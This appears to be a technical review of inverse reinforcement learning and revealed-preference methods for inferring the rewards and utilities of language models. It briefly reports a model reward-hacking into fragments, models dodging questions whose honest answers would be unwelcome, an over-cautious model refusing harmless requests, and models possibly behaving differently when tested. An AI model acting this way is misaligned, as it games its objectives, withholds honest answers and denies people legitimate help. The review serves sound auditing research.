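The sum runs over the round's pairs, and dᵢ is the difference between the two replies in feature i. Here p is the probability, under the fitted reward, that the tuned model's reply is preferred, and p · (1 − p) is averaged over the posterior. The constant α, which Bou and colleagues fix in advance, converts reward differences into log-odds. No term in the sum can be negative, so no data can widen the posterior, and only imperfect optimization could make the log-determinant rise.

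The posterior can narrow even if tuning didn't change the model. The product p · (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, which happens when the fitted reward scores the two models' replies equally. A pair adds 0.25 · α² · dᵢ² to the precision at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 · α² · dᵢ² at p = 0.9. If Bou and colleagues had compared a model with an identical copy of itself, the posterior would have narrowed around zero, probably faster than it did in the real experiment.

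A falling log-determinant can also hide that the data contain no information about one of the weights. Suppose a reward has two features, rudeness and length, and all replies are equally long. Both weights start with a variance of 1, and each round contains 36 pairs that differ by 1 in rudeness, with α = 1 and p close to one half. Each round then adds 9 to the precision of the rudeness weight and nothing to that of the length weight.

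| Rounds completed | Variance of the rudeness weight | Variance of the length weight | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 1 | −3.33 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 1 | −3.83 |

After five rounds, the length weight is exactly as uncertain as it was under the prior, and more rounds would not change that. The actual experiment was similar. Its replies were about 20 tokens long, so the pairs could reveal little about any reward for length.

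When two features vary together, the approximation understates the uncertainty in their weights. Suppose that whenever two replies differ in politeness, they differ by the same amount in brevity. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 0.2, weights of 0.1 and 0.1 fit as well as 1.1 and −0.9. With the same numbers of pairs as before, the exact posterior for each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71 after five rounds, and more data would hardly reduce it. The approximation gives 0.15, because it treats the weights as independent and counts all the information about their sum as information about each one. An auditor who relied on it would be far too confident about the reward for a polite but long reply. Bou and colleagues use internal representations with many dimensions as features, and these dimensions are usually correlated.

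Bou and colleagues settle other ambiguities before the calculation by choosing α, which sets the scale of the reward, and by fixing the features. If the training reward depended on something that no weighted sum of those features can express, the posterior would still narrow, but around the best approximation such a sum can give. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards over fixed features are restrictive for complex behavior.

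The five rounds reduce sampling error, but they don't help identify the reward, because all of them contain the same kind of pair. With exact inference, updating five times gives the same posterior as fitting all the pairs at once. The first section explains this distinction between estimating a quantity and identifying it. The posterior's width is still useful for judging whether enough pairs have been collected for a given reward function.

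A diagnostic in the same study has a similar weakness. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about a reply's reward correlates at 0.989 with the reply's distance from the training data, and concluded that the method reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. In their model, the variance of a reply's reward is the sum of each weight's variance times the square of the corresponding feature. They centered the features on the training average, so this sum tends to grow with a reply's distance from that average. The prior alone would therefore give a strong correlation, even before the model was fitted to any data.

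### Retraining a model on the reconstructed reward

All three studies also tested their reconstructions by using them as training rewards. In the study by Joselowitz and colleagues, Pythia 70M produced toxic text 12.4 percent of the time before training, 6.2 percent after training on the reconstruction, and 6.7 percent after training on the known reward. Training on a reconstruction from a badly tuned model raised the rate to 16.5 percent. For Pythia 410M, the rate was about 22 percent after training on either the reconstruction or the known reward, but it was 24 percent before training, so this comparison has little power to detect a bad reconstruction.

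Bou and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward from each round's posterior. The first-round reward led to what they call reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. The model's continuations shrank to fragments such as "Edit. And", and it ended up more toxic than models trained on later rewards. From the second round on, continuations were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the known reward.

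The failure probably occurred because the pairs contained few or no fragments of this kind. The first-round reward for them was therefore an extrapolation, and training moved the model toward replies that the extrapolation overrated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the general limitation that a fixed record of behavior contains no information about alternatives nobody tried. The result shows that the first reward was a poor estimate, but it doesn't show that narrowing the posterior prevents reward hacking, because the posterior narrows by construction. The later rewards drew on both more pairs and further optimization. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of pairs and equal amounts of optimization would at least separate those two influences.

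The retrained models of Beigi and colleagues came close to the originals. The next table compares them with models trained by two methods that copy the tuned model without a separate reward. Imitation trains the untuned model directly on the tuned model's replies, and DPO trains it to prefer those replies to the untuned model's.

| Model | KL divergence from the original tuned model | Average known reward | Win rate against the original |
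|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the reconstruction | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining on the reconstruction recovered 94 percent of the original gain in known reward. The KL divergence improved less, falling by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. These figures are probably averages per token rather than totals for whole replies. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.046 between whole replies would have kept the untuned model's win rate above about 35 percent, but it was 18.2 percent. If the figures are per token, 0.024 adds up to 2.4 over a reply of 100 tokens, and the two models' probabilities for particular replies could still differ considerably.

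DPO copied the original model best, and the calculation with Bayes' rule explains why. On such pairs, the best fit makes β times the new model's log ratio equal to the original's, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. At β = 1, the exact optimum is the original tuned policy. A method can therefore reproduce the behavior by matching the odds between two models, without identifying the training reward.

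### Why matching behavior does not single out a reward

Retraining to the optimum under the original conditions gives the same policy for every reward in the identified set, so researchers cannot use it to tell those rewards apart, however precisely they measure the result. They learn more if careful retraining does not reproduce the original behavior, because then either the reconstruction is wrong or one of the two training runs stopped short of its optimum.

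Retraining can hide a large error in the scale of the reconstructed reward. The contrastive fit estimates the reward divided by β, so if the original training used β = 0.1, the reconstructed gaps are ten times too large. At the exact optimum, a model retrained on them with β = 0.1 would give reply C in the three-reply example more than 99.9 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. But for a later stage of their work, Beigi and colleagues list settings that adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. With such settings, the retrained model would stop at roughly the right distance from the reference policy, and the scale error would go unnoticed.

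Summary scores also fail to rule out some rewards outside the identified set. Two models with quite different styles can have a 50 percent win rate against each other if the judge has no preference between the styles. A low toxicity rate is compatible with many rewards, including one that favors empty replies.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that a better fit to the labels can go with a worse reconstruction. Its method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the reconstruction gets wrong or scores almost equally. The researchers prove that requiring a wider margin on these pairs shrinks the set of acceptable rewards. But this requirement comes from the analyst, not from new observations of the model. The failures are likely to include pairs in which the tuned model happened to give the worse reply,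 and requiring that reply to score higher excludes the true reward.

They fitted rewards to 20,000 pairs per model and measured both how well each reward classified text and how far it lay from the known reward. Their distance ignores differences in scale and overall level and runs from 0 to 2. F1 is a measure of classification that equals 1 when there are no errors. These are results for Pythia 410M with maximum-entropy fitting, their name for a Bradley–Terry fit:

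| How the method chose failures | F1 | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight on failures | 0.760 | 0.71 |
| By checking against known toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.63 |
| By the reconstruction's own margins | 0.802 | 0.82 |

The best classifier was the farthest from the known reward, although the paper's text states the opposite. The closest reconstruction used toxicity labels, which an outside auditor of an unknown reward would not have. Maximum-margin fitting gave the same pattern. When Patel and colleagues retrained another model, SmolLM2-360M, on a failure-weighted reward, about 6 percent of its output was toxic, compared with 9 percent for the standard method and 4 percent for the known reward. Better results after retraining are a good reason to use a reward but weak evidence that it resembles the original.

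Beigi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They seek a reward that explains the change in behavior and supports repairs, and do not claim to recover the exact training reward. They broke their reconstruction network down into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few parts that are easier to interpret. They then flagged the features most active on replies already known to exploit a flawed reward. For a reward biased toward length, these included features for repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. In a model that was too cautious, penalizing the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. The repair evidently worked, but the features belong to the reconstruction network. They describe how tuned replies differ from untuned ones and are not evidence of a goal inside the tuned model.

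### Larger models and independent replication

*Insights from the Inverse*, *The Alignment Auditor* and *Learning from Failures* share several authors, and all study toxicity in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. *IR³* is by a separate group and covers more kinds of reward, but it uses a different method, so it does not replicate their results. Its largest test, on Llama-3-8B, gave a rank correlation of 0.89, the same as for Llama-2-7B.

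The evidence on model size is mixed. Bou and colleagues found better reconstructions for larger models, up to about a billion parameters. Patel and colleagues found that reconstructions improved up to 360 million parameters and got slightly worse at 410 million. They left models above 70 billion to future work. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) still lists this as an open question: when does behavior identify a hidden reward, and how does identification degrade when inputs change?

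A larger model could make the log ratio easier or harder to estimate, but it would not remove the prompt constants. A more informative experiment would tune a large open-weight model on a known reward, save it at several points during training, and compare exact log ratios with the known reward gaps between replies to the same prompt. This would measure how close real tuning comes to the optimum that the inversion assumes, without the added error of a fitted reward network.

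## Inferring a utility from a model's decisions

The methods so far infer a reward for replies by comparing a tuned model with its reference policy. Other researchers ask a model to make decisions, such as whether a patient is ill or which of two events it would prefer, and use its answers to fit a utility for the outcomes that the options describe. Because this calculation does not use a reference policy, the utility describes the finished model's choices and does not estimate the training reward.

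### Choices that no utility can explain

Before fitting a utility, a researcher can check whether any utility would fit. Economists have an exact test for choices made within a budget. Suppose a shopper has two dollars to spend each day and makes these purchases:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Price of cherries | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Banana |
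| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cherries |

On day 1 she could have bought the banana and kept a dollar, so she seems to prefer the apple to the banana. By the same reasoning, her choice on day 2 suggests she prefers the banana to the cherries, and her choice on day 3 suggests she prefers the cherries to the apple. Any two of these preferences are consistent, but a utility that fitted all three would have to rank the apple above itself.

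The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, and the preference is strict if the other cost less. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines a violation as a cycle of these comparisons with at least one strict step. Under the version of Afriat's theorem in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility that increases with quantity makes every purchase the best affordable one. If a record passes, no further test of the same purchases can show that the shopper was not maximizing a utility.

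Real choosers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how badly a record fails. When counting what the shopper could have afforded, they shrink every budget by the same factor until the loops disappear. That factor is the efficiency index. In the example, it is 0.5 because each rejected fruit cost half the budget. If each had cost 1.90, the index would be 0.95.

Researchers can give a language model the test by describing prices and a budget in the prompt. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's index averaged more than 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision. People did much worse in data that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analyze in *GARP-EFM*. Only 20 of 154 satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.87. But each person divided 50 budgets among three goods, while GPT-3.5 had two goods and a limited number of budgets, so its choices had fewer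 chances to conflict. Rawat adds that such results change with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and that the theory assumes a real budget, which a prompt only approximates.

### What a consistent record leaves open

Without day 3, the shopper's record passes the test. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the apple, the banana and the cherries would explain it, and so would 100, 2 and 1. The purchases reveal the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. The logit model recovers the gaps only because it assumes a particular kind of randomness in people's choices.

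A record of choices can also satisfy GARP even if the chooser never pursued the utility that fits it. A two-line program that always spends a third of its budget on each of three goods will never violate GARP, because its purchases maximize the product of the three quantities. Yet the program doesn't compute that product or compare baskets. Andrews separately warns that a perfectly coherent model may have a terrible objective.

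### Diagnoses and their implied costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted utilities to language models' medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four simplified diagnostic problems. Two problems, about structural heart disease and diabetes, used patient records. The other two, about fever and crying in children, used probability models that clinicians specified.

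For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. This gave three possible actions. If p is the probability of illness, their expected costs are

diagnose the illness: (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm

rule it out: p · cost of a missed case

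defer: cost of deferring

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, the best policy is to rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it above 50 percent and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used a logit to allow for random departures from such a rule, and chose the penalties that made the model's decisions most probable. As in any logit, the scale is arbitrary, so only the ratios between penalties are meaningful. They also assumed that the penalty for deferring is the same whether or not the patient is ill, which is a claim about preferences that a doctor might well reject.

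The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier stated probability in the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
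| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their objectives poorly. They all tended to overstate how much weight they gave missed cases relative to false alarms. Asking for the costs again with a particular patient's details slightly improved two models' descriptions and made DeepSeek-R1's worse. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. That could explain much of the small difference for Llama, but hardly the 58-point difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

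A model can be highly consistent without weighing errors carefully. In some conditions the models deferred almost every time, and a near-zero penalty for deferring fits that behavior almost perfectly. When a model always defers, many ratios between the penalties for a missed case and a false alarm fit equally well, so its decisions show very little about how it would trade one error against the other.

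Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The fitted cost ratios usually moved toward the requested ones, but some didn't move far enough, some moved too far and some moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning had ratios near the requested ones most often, and DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved in the wrong direction most often. Under these instructions, between 74 and 77 percent of each model's decisions were consistent with its newly fitted costs.

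If a model's beliefs and costs are separate parts of its decision making, we should be able to predict the effect of changing one of them. To predict how much each instruction would reduce losses, the researchers replaced the fitted costs with the requested ones and left the stated probabilities unchanged. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. To test beliefs, they put accurate probabilities in the prompt and assumed that the costs stayed fixed, and the correlation was −0.26. The accurate probabilities had made the models more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Refitting the costs after each change raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75. These higher correlations are weaker support than they appear, because the refitted costs came from the same decisions whose effects they were used to predict.

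### Separating what a model believes from what it values

The models also became more decisive when the prompt contained only their own earlier estimate. The decisions fit two explanations. Seeing a number may have changed how the models weighed errors, or, without the number in the prompt, they may have acted on a different probability from the one they had stated.

A model that cannot defer might treat a patient whenever its stated risk exceeds 20 percent. At that threshold, the two possible errors have equal expected losses, so 0.2 times the loss from a missed case equals 0.8 times the loss from a false alarm. The model therefore appears to weight a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. But it would treat the same patients if it acted on a probability of 40 percent whenever it stated 20 percent. In that case, 0.4 times the loss from a missed case equals 0.6 times the loss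 from a false alarm, and the ratio is only 1.5.

In general, it treats when

(p / (1 − p)) · (cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm) > 1

The model's decisions stay the same if every patient's odds of illness are multiplied by some number and the cost ratio is divided by the same number. In the example, the odds at the threshold rise from 1/4 to 2/3 and the cost ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, both by a factor of 2.67. Allowing the model to defer doesn't solve the problem, because it adds a second unknown cost along with a second threshold.

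The stated probability is extra evidence that could settle the matter, but only if the model acts on it. Yamin and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by an average of about 10 percent, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five separate estimates changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. These checks cover only random errors, and the error in the example is systematic.

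They also tested whether a patient's true condition helps predict the model's decision once its stated probability is known. If it does, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out. But a model that always acts as if the probability were 40 percent when it states 20 percent would pass this test, because its stated probability still determines the belief it acts on.

Bets offer another way to separate a model's beliefs from its utility. If a dollar is worth the same to the model whether or not the patient is ill, the odds at which it switches from betting against illness to betting on it reveal how likely it thinks illness is. Andrews describes an exact test, published by Echenique and Saito in 2015, of whether a record of such choices fits a single belief and a single concave utility of money. Andrews found no study that had applied the test to a language model. The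 method depends on the assumption that illness doesn't change the dollar's value to the model. If money were worth twice as much to the model when the patient is ill, it would bet as though the odds of illness were twice as high as it believes.

### Preferences over states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models directly which outcomes they preferred. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. For each question, the models had to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around its own average, following a normal distribution.

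The larger models gave very consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. As models grew, the fitted utilities predicted held-out answers better, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

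The researchers estimated exchange rates between lives by fitting a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b for each country to the utility of saving N people. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This rate depends heavily on a, which measures how much the utility changes with the number of people saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of 1.26 to 1 when a is 1, and 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. In both cases, the model has the same preference between saving equal numbers of people from the two countries. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries when utility depends little on how many people are saved.

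The model's beliefs affect its choices here too. The question in the prompt is which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so the answer depends on what the model infers from each sentence. If it assumes that people in one country have less access to treatment, it may prefer to save them because of that assumption, not because of the value it places on their nationality.

Critics also object to the forced choice. A model that has no preference, or would otherwise decline to rank lives, still has to pick a letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to choose "A" whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They averaged the results from the two orders, which turns such answers into a tie. Because averaging improved the fit, they argued that the models were expressing indifference. But averaging would improve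 the fit for any answers that depended on position rather than content, including those of a model that had failed to compare the options.

To test whether wording mattered, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the request and placed it after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these versions. These results make it unlikely that the rankings depend on phrasing, but they don't address the objection to forced choice if every version still required one of two answers. Andrews considers it contested that coherent values emerge with scale, citing stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that found substantial incoherence.

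### Whether the preferences carry over

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that Mazeika and colleagues recorded only what models say they prefer. They required each of 20 models to start on the task it chose. In one experiment, models could do a shorter or longer version of the same task, and they picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work. In another, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time.

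Requiring the model to do the work makes its choice less hypothetical, but gives it a stake only if it cares which task it does. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, in line with *Utility Engineering*. On occupational tasks, this trend was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero once Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias toward the option in one position. They prefer the results with all models included because they regard position-driven choices as incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged such choices, treating them as ties.

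Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised compared the pieces.

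| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role or "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result was indistinguishable from chance, however large the gap in utility. Because the plea worked, the models cannot already have been writing as well as they could. Harmful outcomes also had an effect, which suggests that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not act as incentives. This does not imply that the models have no preferences, since a human translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for either.

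*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where planning and discounting no longer matter. Predicted and observed outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

### A value or a summary of outputs

Whether a fitted utility describes something the model values depends partly on what it means to have a value. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose some things over others, and take no position on whether models have experiences. By this definition, a utility describes the model's preferences if it predicts choices in many kinds of situation, whatever happens inside the network. A ranking that predicts little beyond forced choices would describe only a disposition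 to answer one type of question.

On a stricter view, a model has a utility only if its network represents how good an outcome is and this representation causes its choices. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models do have "genuine internal utilities". They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as utilities fitted without access to that activity.

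A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose. For example, a probe might predict a network's answers from its representation of how most people would rate an event, even if the network used that representation only when asked for a rating. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that their method describes observable behavior, not the mechanism that produces it.

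Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* gives some evidence about whether a model's forced choices and open-ended answers draw on a common representation. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to express the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. In open-ended questions, it still named its highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent before training. If the earlier figure was measured against the old utilities and the later one against the new utilities, the change carried over to open-ended questions, which the training had not covered, as one would expect if the representation is shared. But the training could alter nearly all of the network's weights, so it may have changed the two kinds of answer separately. A more direct test would alter only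 the activity that the probe reads and check whether both kinds of answer change together.

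## Using a recovered reward with other prompts and other models

Someone who has recovered a reward from one model may want to train a second model on it, or use it to score text from elsewhere. Training the second model on any reward in the identified set gives the same result as long as the prompts and replies stay the same. But if the users or tools change, two rewards that fit the original behavior equally well can lead to opposite behavior.

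### Tuning another model on the same prompts

Suppose the second model has the policy ρ before tuning, and its developers use a KL penalty of strength β′. The optimum is then proportional to ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β′), and prompt constants cancel from it just as they did for the first model. The developers can therefore use the implied reward in place of the training reward, which gives

π_new(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^(β / β′)

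In the three-reply example, tuning multiplied the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.71, 1 and 3 before any rescaling. If the second model starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and β′ equals β, its probabilities after tuning are 0.09, 0.32 and 0.58. The exponent is 1, so the developers don't need to know β either.

Prompt constants make no difference even if training stops early or the network cannot represent the optimum. The prompts come from a data set, so the constants change the objective by the same amount for every policy. They can make updates from sampled replies noisier, but some training methods remove them. GRPO, for example, samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the rewards of the group, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

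*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the formula without training the second model. It uses the log ratio between the tuned and untuned versions of a small model to steer a larger model of the same family during generation. The models are flow models, which turn random noise into an output step by step. The steering uses only the gradient of the log ratio with respect to the output, so adding a constant to the log ratio has no effect.

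### Where the recovered gaps stop being reliable

The second model may often give replies that the first model almost never gave. Suppose the training reward scores reply D at −5 and all other replies at 0. The first model's reference policy gave D once in a billion replies, so training never sampled D and D's log ratio stayed near 0. If the second model initially gives D 30 percent of the time, tuning it on the true reward at β′ = 1 would cut this to 0.3 percent, while tuning it on the recovered reward would leave it at 30 percent.

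With DPO, the training data may not determine a reward for such a reply. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which the comparisons cover only two of three replies. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the rejected reply has zero probability, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the preferred reply and the uncompared one. An observer can compute an implied reward for the third reply, but it reflects the starting point and course of training rather than any labeler's judgment.

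A separate reward model can score replies to any prompt, but tuning optimized the policy only on the training prompts. On other prompts, the log ratio reflects how the weight updates happened to generalize, so it may differ from the score the reward model would give the same replies.

Scores for unfinished replies depend on what is likely to follow. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that learn from labels for whole replies and then split the log ratio into scores for tokens or steps, so that no one has to label each step. But a token's log ratio includes a soft value that depends on the first model's reference policy. In the earlier example, the log ratio of "Sure," is 1.10 higher than that of "Sorry". If a second model continues "Sure," with "at length" 95 percent of the time instead of 50, then under the same rewards for whole replies, "Sure," is worth only 0.32 more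 than "Sorry". A search that ranked the second model's partial replies by the old token scores would favor "Sure," far too strongly.

Comparisons across prompts also depend on each prompt's constant, which behavior does not determine. A developer who kept the thousand highest-scoring pairs of prompt and reply as training data would therefore be selecting partly on these constants. *Reward Auditor* (2025) ignores the constant only when comparing replies to the same prompt. When the reference model is unavailable, it treats π_ref as 1 for every reply, so the score becomes the tuned model's log probability and again includes the reference policy's tendencies as part of the reward.

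### Changed users and tools

When users or tools respond unpredictably, the recovered reward can fail even if the observer knows the policy exactly. Let T₁ be the transition probabilities under which the observer saw the policy, and T₂ those of the new setting. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that for any true reward R₁ and any function L(s, a), some reward R₂ satisfies two conditions:

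- Under T₁, R₂ has the same average as R₁ for every state and action, so it leads to the same policy.
- Under T₂, R₂ has the average L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof treats each condition as a linear equation in the rewards for the possible next states. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so both equations can hold at once, whatever L is.

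The earlier clarifying-question example illustrates this. The table adds a third reward to the two that fitted the model's behavior there. The last column again shows how often a new model would ask a clarifying question if half of its users left.

| Reward if the user gives details | Reward if the user leaves | Average when 20% leave | Average when 50% leave | How often the new model asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
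| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 2.68 | −9.82 | 0.18 | −3.57 | 3% |
| −2.32 | 10.18 | 0.18 | 3.93 | 98% |

All three rewards fit the original model's behavior perfectly, so we can't use that behavior to rule out the third, even though it favors users leaving, which no developer would want.

Skalse and Abate prove that, because of such ambiguity, the recovered reward is also not guaranteed in general to have the right optimal policies under new transitions. They prove the same for a changed discount factor when behavior cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping.

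These theorems allow rewards of any size. The average shifts from 0.18 to −3.57 only if the two user responses in the table differ by 12.5 in reward. If the share of users who leave had risen only from 20 to 21 percent, the same shift would require a difference of 375. An analyst with good reason to believe that the responses differ by at most 10 could conclude that this one-point rise moves the average by at most 0.1.

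### Rewards that do not depend on the next state

Skalse and colleagues point out that their strong result requires the reward to depend on what happens after the action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, its average is the same under any transition probabilities, and reward can't be redistributed among next states. Potential shaping is still possible, but it has only one free number per state. In the engine example, an observer can't adjust the values of high and low mileage for one decision without affecting every other decision that leads to them, so the new averages can't all be arbitrary.

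This restriction offers less protection in conversations than it seems to, because the state is the whole text so far. That text includes the user's latest message, so the reward for the model's next message can depend on how the user responded. Suppose the clarifying question has a reward of −9.82, and any reply after the user supplies details has a reward of 12.5. Neither reward depends on the next state, but the totals are still 2.68 when the user gives details and −9.82 when the user leaves, as in the table's second row. Different questions lead to different texts, so an analyst could choose such offsetting rewards separately for each question.

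A reward recovered from one group of users is therefore a poor basis for training an agent to serve another group, unless something besides the agent's behavior shows how much each response matters. The same is true if the agent switches to a search engine that returns different results. Switching to a different calculator isn't a problem if both give the same answers, because the transitions stay the same.

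### Learning from several environments

Fu and colleagues introduced the term "disentangled" in 2018 for a reward that gives the correct optimal policy under every set of transition probabilities in some range, according to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Observing behavior under the same reward in several environments can reveal such a reward. Two environments are enough if they meet the value-distinguishing condition discussed earlier, because a reward known up to one overall constant works in any environment with the same states and actions.

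Rolland and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for a particular new environment. Two observed policies determine the optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing a policy there as well would not narrow the set of rewards. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix described earlier must raise its rank by exactly n, the number of states. In their model of an investing firm, two policies did not identify the reward, but they determined the optimal policy in a third environment with much larger swings in productivity. An observer cannot infer a bonus for productive periods from the firm's decisions, but the bonus would matter only if someone reused the reward for a firm that could raise its productivity.

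These results assume that the policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly the rank condition can mislead when they are not, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in one state and 0 in another, but its actions hardly affect which state comes next in either of the two observed environments. The negative of the true reward therefore explains the behavior almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the negated reward earns a discounted total 4.81 below the best achievable, with a discount factor of 0.9.

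They replace the rank condition with an angle. In each environment, some changes to the reward leave behavior the same. The angle measures how differently the two environments' sets of such changes are oriented, leaving out the constant shift that both sets contain. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to the error in fitting the observed policies, divided by the squared sine of half this angle. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. In a simulated grid where one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger wind increased the angle, and the recovered reward worked better under a south wind that neither agent had faced. They also prove that, if the rewards have a known maximum size, a reward recovered from a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones with limited loss.

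The choice of environments can matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose which environment to observe the next demonstration in. It proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce it.

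In one test, they generated ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees, collected 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 12.6 |
| Reward from all ten environments in turn | 19.6 |
| Copying the behavior from one environment | 20.0 |
| Reward from one environment | 24.4 |

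A recovered reward transferred better than copied behavior only when it came from several environments, and a reward from one environment did worse than copying. This matters because people often prefer rewards to copied behavior in the expectation that they will transfer better. In a separate test, the active method often chose mazes whose goals the simulated agent could not reach. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no square it could reach had a special reward.

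For language models, the equivalent would be to tune several copies on the same reward with different simulated users, such as ones who leave at different rates. Developers could do this, but an outsider would have to find models tuned this way that were already released. The experiments also used small problems in which the learner knew every transition probability, which nobody knows for real users.

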